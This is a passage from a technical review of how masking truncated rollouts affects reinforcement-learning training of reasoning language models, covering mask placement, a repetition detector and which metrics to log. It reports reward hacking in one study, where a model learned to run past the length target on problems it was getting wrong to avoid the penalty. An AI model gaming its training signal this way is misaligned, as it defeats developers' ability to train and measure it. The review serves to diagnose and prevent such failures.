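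The difficulty of the training problems may matter more. For its first stage, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used relatively simple problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A model that can usually finish and solve a problem gives few wrong answers for the update to suppress, so masking causes little distortion. Skywork, by contrast, dropped problems that the starting model always or never solved, and 8,000 tokens was a tight limit for many of the rest.

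The position of the mask may also explain why the studies disagree. Only He and colleagues compared masking before and after the mean, and the harmful result came from masking before it. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes masking out the whole sample, which could mean either. Even if the studies that reported gains masked after the mean, this would explain only part of the conflict, because Skywork's milder mask also brought no gain at 32,000 tokens.

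Whether a team recommends masking could also depend on how long it trains. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems and found that masking every truncated rollout raised accuracy quickly at first, but accuracy then declined and settled at a lower level.

One experiment could separate most of these causes by training the same model on the same problems with each mask position and with no mask, at limits of 8,000 and 24,000 tokens. It would test all six versions at a limit of 32,000 tokens every hundred training steps.

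### Masking only some truncated rollouts

Li and colleagues propose leaving a truncated rollout out of the update only if it has reached the length limit, has not already given a wrong answer and does not end in a repeated passage. The software masks rollouts that meet these conditions with a set probability. The remaining truncated rollouts keep their low score. The method calculates advantages for the full group before masking, so masked rollouts still count toward the group mean.

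In their experiments, training was steadier and ended with higher accuracy with the conditional mask than with full masking or none. The complete method scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.9% for the best baseline trained and tested at the same limit. Because the complete method also changes the sampling temperature, that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the mask.

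Masking a random 30% of eligible rollouts made responses grow about as fast as masking all of them, and they kept growing towards the token limit. The missing penalty alone doesn't easily explain this growth, since 70% of the eligible rollouts still received the penalty. The conditions may have controlled the quality of long outputs more than their length.

The test for repetition also looks weak. As the paper describes it, the software compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them and treats the rollout as repetitive if they match. This is certain to catch a loop only if the loop's length divides evenly into 128. A 64-token loop repeats exactly twice in each block, so the blocks match and the rollout keeps its penalty, but a 50-token loop is out of step by 28 tokens, so the blocks differ and the software can mask the rollout. Searching for any repeated sequence, as the Phi-4 reward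 does, would catch more loops.

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which unsuccessful rollouts a developer can safely leave out. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer within 4,000 tokens. Correct answers within that target scored 1 and all others scored 0, so the experiment compared masking with a score of zero, not with a negative score. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens before the software cut it off, so most "overlong" rollouts could still finish and the checker could grade their answers.

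| Rollouts left out of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct but overlong | Longer outputs and higher accuracy than with no mask |
| All overlong | After about 200 steps, overlong outputs that were almost all wrong |
| All incorrect | Very short outputs, with reasoning abandoned |
| Correct but overlong, and incorrect but short | Very short outputs again |

The second row comes closest to demonstrating the incentive directly. The update rewarded short correct answers, discouraged short wrong ones, and ignored overlong ones. The model learned to go past the target on problems it was getting wrong, which Wu and colleagues describe as hacking the rule. As with truncation, the ignored outcome became more common because the alternative was a wrong answer that the update punished.

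The first row shows a safer use of the same idea, in which the developer masks only the overlong answers that are known to be correct. This protects sound reasoning and still discourages long failures. It is possible only when the software lets a rollout continue past the target length and grades it. With a hard cut-off there is usually no answer to grade, so the developer must treat promising and hopeless rollouts alike.

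Wu and colleagues got the best balance of length and accuracy without a mask. They set the token limit to 4,000 and scored every unfinished rollout 0, the same as a wrong answer. This lowered the average length of unsuccessful rollouts from about 6,000 tokens to 4,000, and they think it weakened a misleading association in the training data between being short and being correct.

### When the mask removes most of the batch

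Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a run that failed for a simpler reason. Verma turned on a recommended setting that masks truncated rollouts, but a large fraction of the rollouts were long for legitimate reasons and regularly hit the length limit, so the mask discarded most of the batch. The reward stopped improving, and nothing in the training loss showed why.

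The cause was a shortage of comparisons. If the mask comes before the mean, a group needs at least two finished rollouts with different scores to produce an update. When 40% of rollouts are truncated, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have at most one finished answer. When 90% are truncated, as on the hard logic puzzles in *Honesty over Accuracy*, 81% of groups do. Groups of 16 reduce this to 51%, but many of the rest contain only wrong answers. If the mask comes after the mean, a single correct answer can still produce an update because it scores above the zeros given to truncated rollouts.

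This failure differs from Skywork's, where the update still had plenty of finished answers but pushed the model in an unhelpful direction. In Verma's run, the update had almost no finished answers to use. Verma gives no figures and reports no comparison run, so the diagnosis rests on Verma's reading of the logs, but the arithmetic makes it believable. Verma recommended raising the token limit until normal reasoning could finish. Masking is a reasonable default when truncation is a rare accident, though in that case it changes very little.

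### What to log during training

A developer who masks truncated rollouts should record the truncation rate, the overall accuracy and the accuracy of finished answers. The accuracy of finished answers can be misleading on its own, although it seems to measure reasoning without interference from the length limit. In the Skywork run, it was the only one of the three that improved under the harmful mask.

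Suppose a model starts with 40% of its rollouts truncated and gets half of the finished ones right. Three quite different changes could follow:

| | Truncation rate | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| The model reasons better | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| The model stops finishing its weaker attempts | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| The model finishes more often by guessing | 20% | 40% | 32% |

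The middle two rows have the same accuracy on finished answers, though one model has improved and the other now solves fewer problems. Overall accuracy distinguishes these two, but it also rises in the last row, where the model has mostly learned to guess. Together, the two accuracies and the truncation rate distinguish all three cases.

Overall accuracy must count truncated rollouts in its denominator. *GlyphBench* (2026), which trains language models on games and then tests their reasoning, counts them and still gives credit when a truncated response contains a correct answer. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, training lowered the truncation rate from 22.55% to 6.54% and the average response length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Without the truncated responses, the comparison would have covered 77% of the original model's attempts and 93% of the trained model's.

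Plotting the truncation rate over the whole run is also useful. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses were truncated at the start of training, but the rate fell quickly and stayed low. The paper uses this to argue that its later gains did not come from uncontrolled growth in length. After reading samples from runs whose accuracy had dropped, Chen and colleagues recommend tracking the share of responses that finish.

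Verma would also track the share of the batch that each filter removes. When truncated rollouts are masked, that share should equal the truncation rate, and if it is higher, another setting is also discarding data. Counting the groups in which at least one unmasked rollout has a nonzero advantage would show more directly how much of the batch the model can still learn from.

Finished answers may improve because the model reasons better or because it finishes a narrower selection of attempts. These figures can't be used to tell which, because the mix of problems behind them changes as truncation changes. To find out, a developer needs to test saved versions of the model on a fixed set of problems, with a token limit high enough for nearly every response to finish. He et al. did this with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the apparent advantage of masking disappeared.
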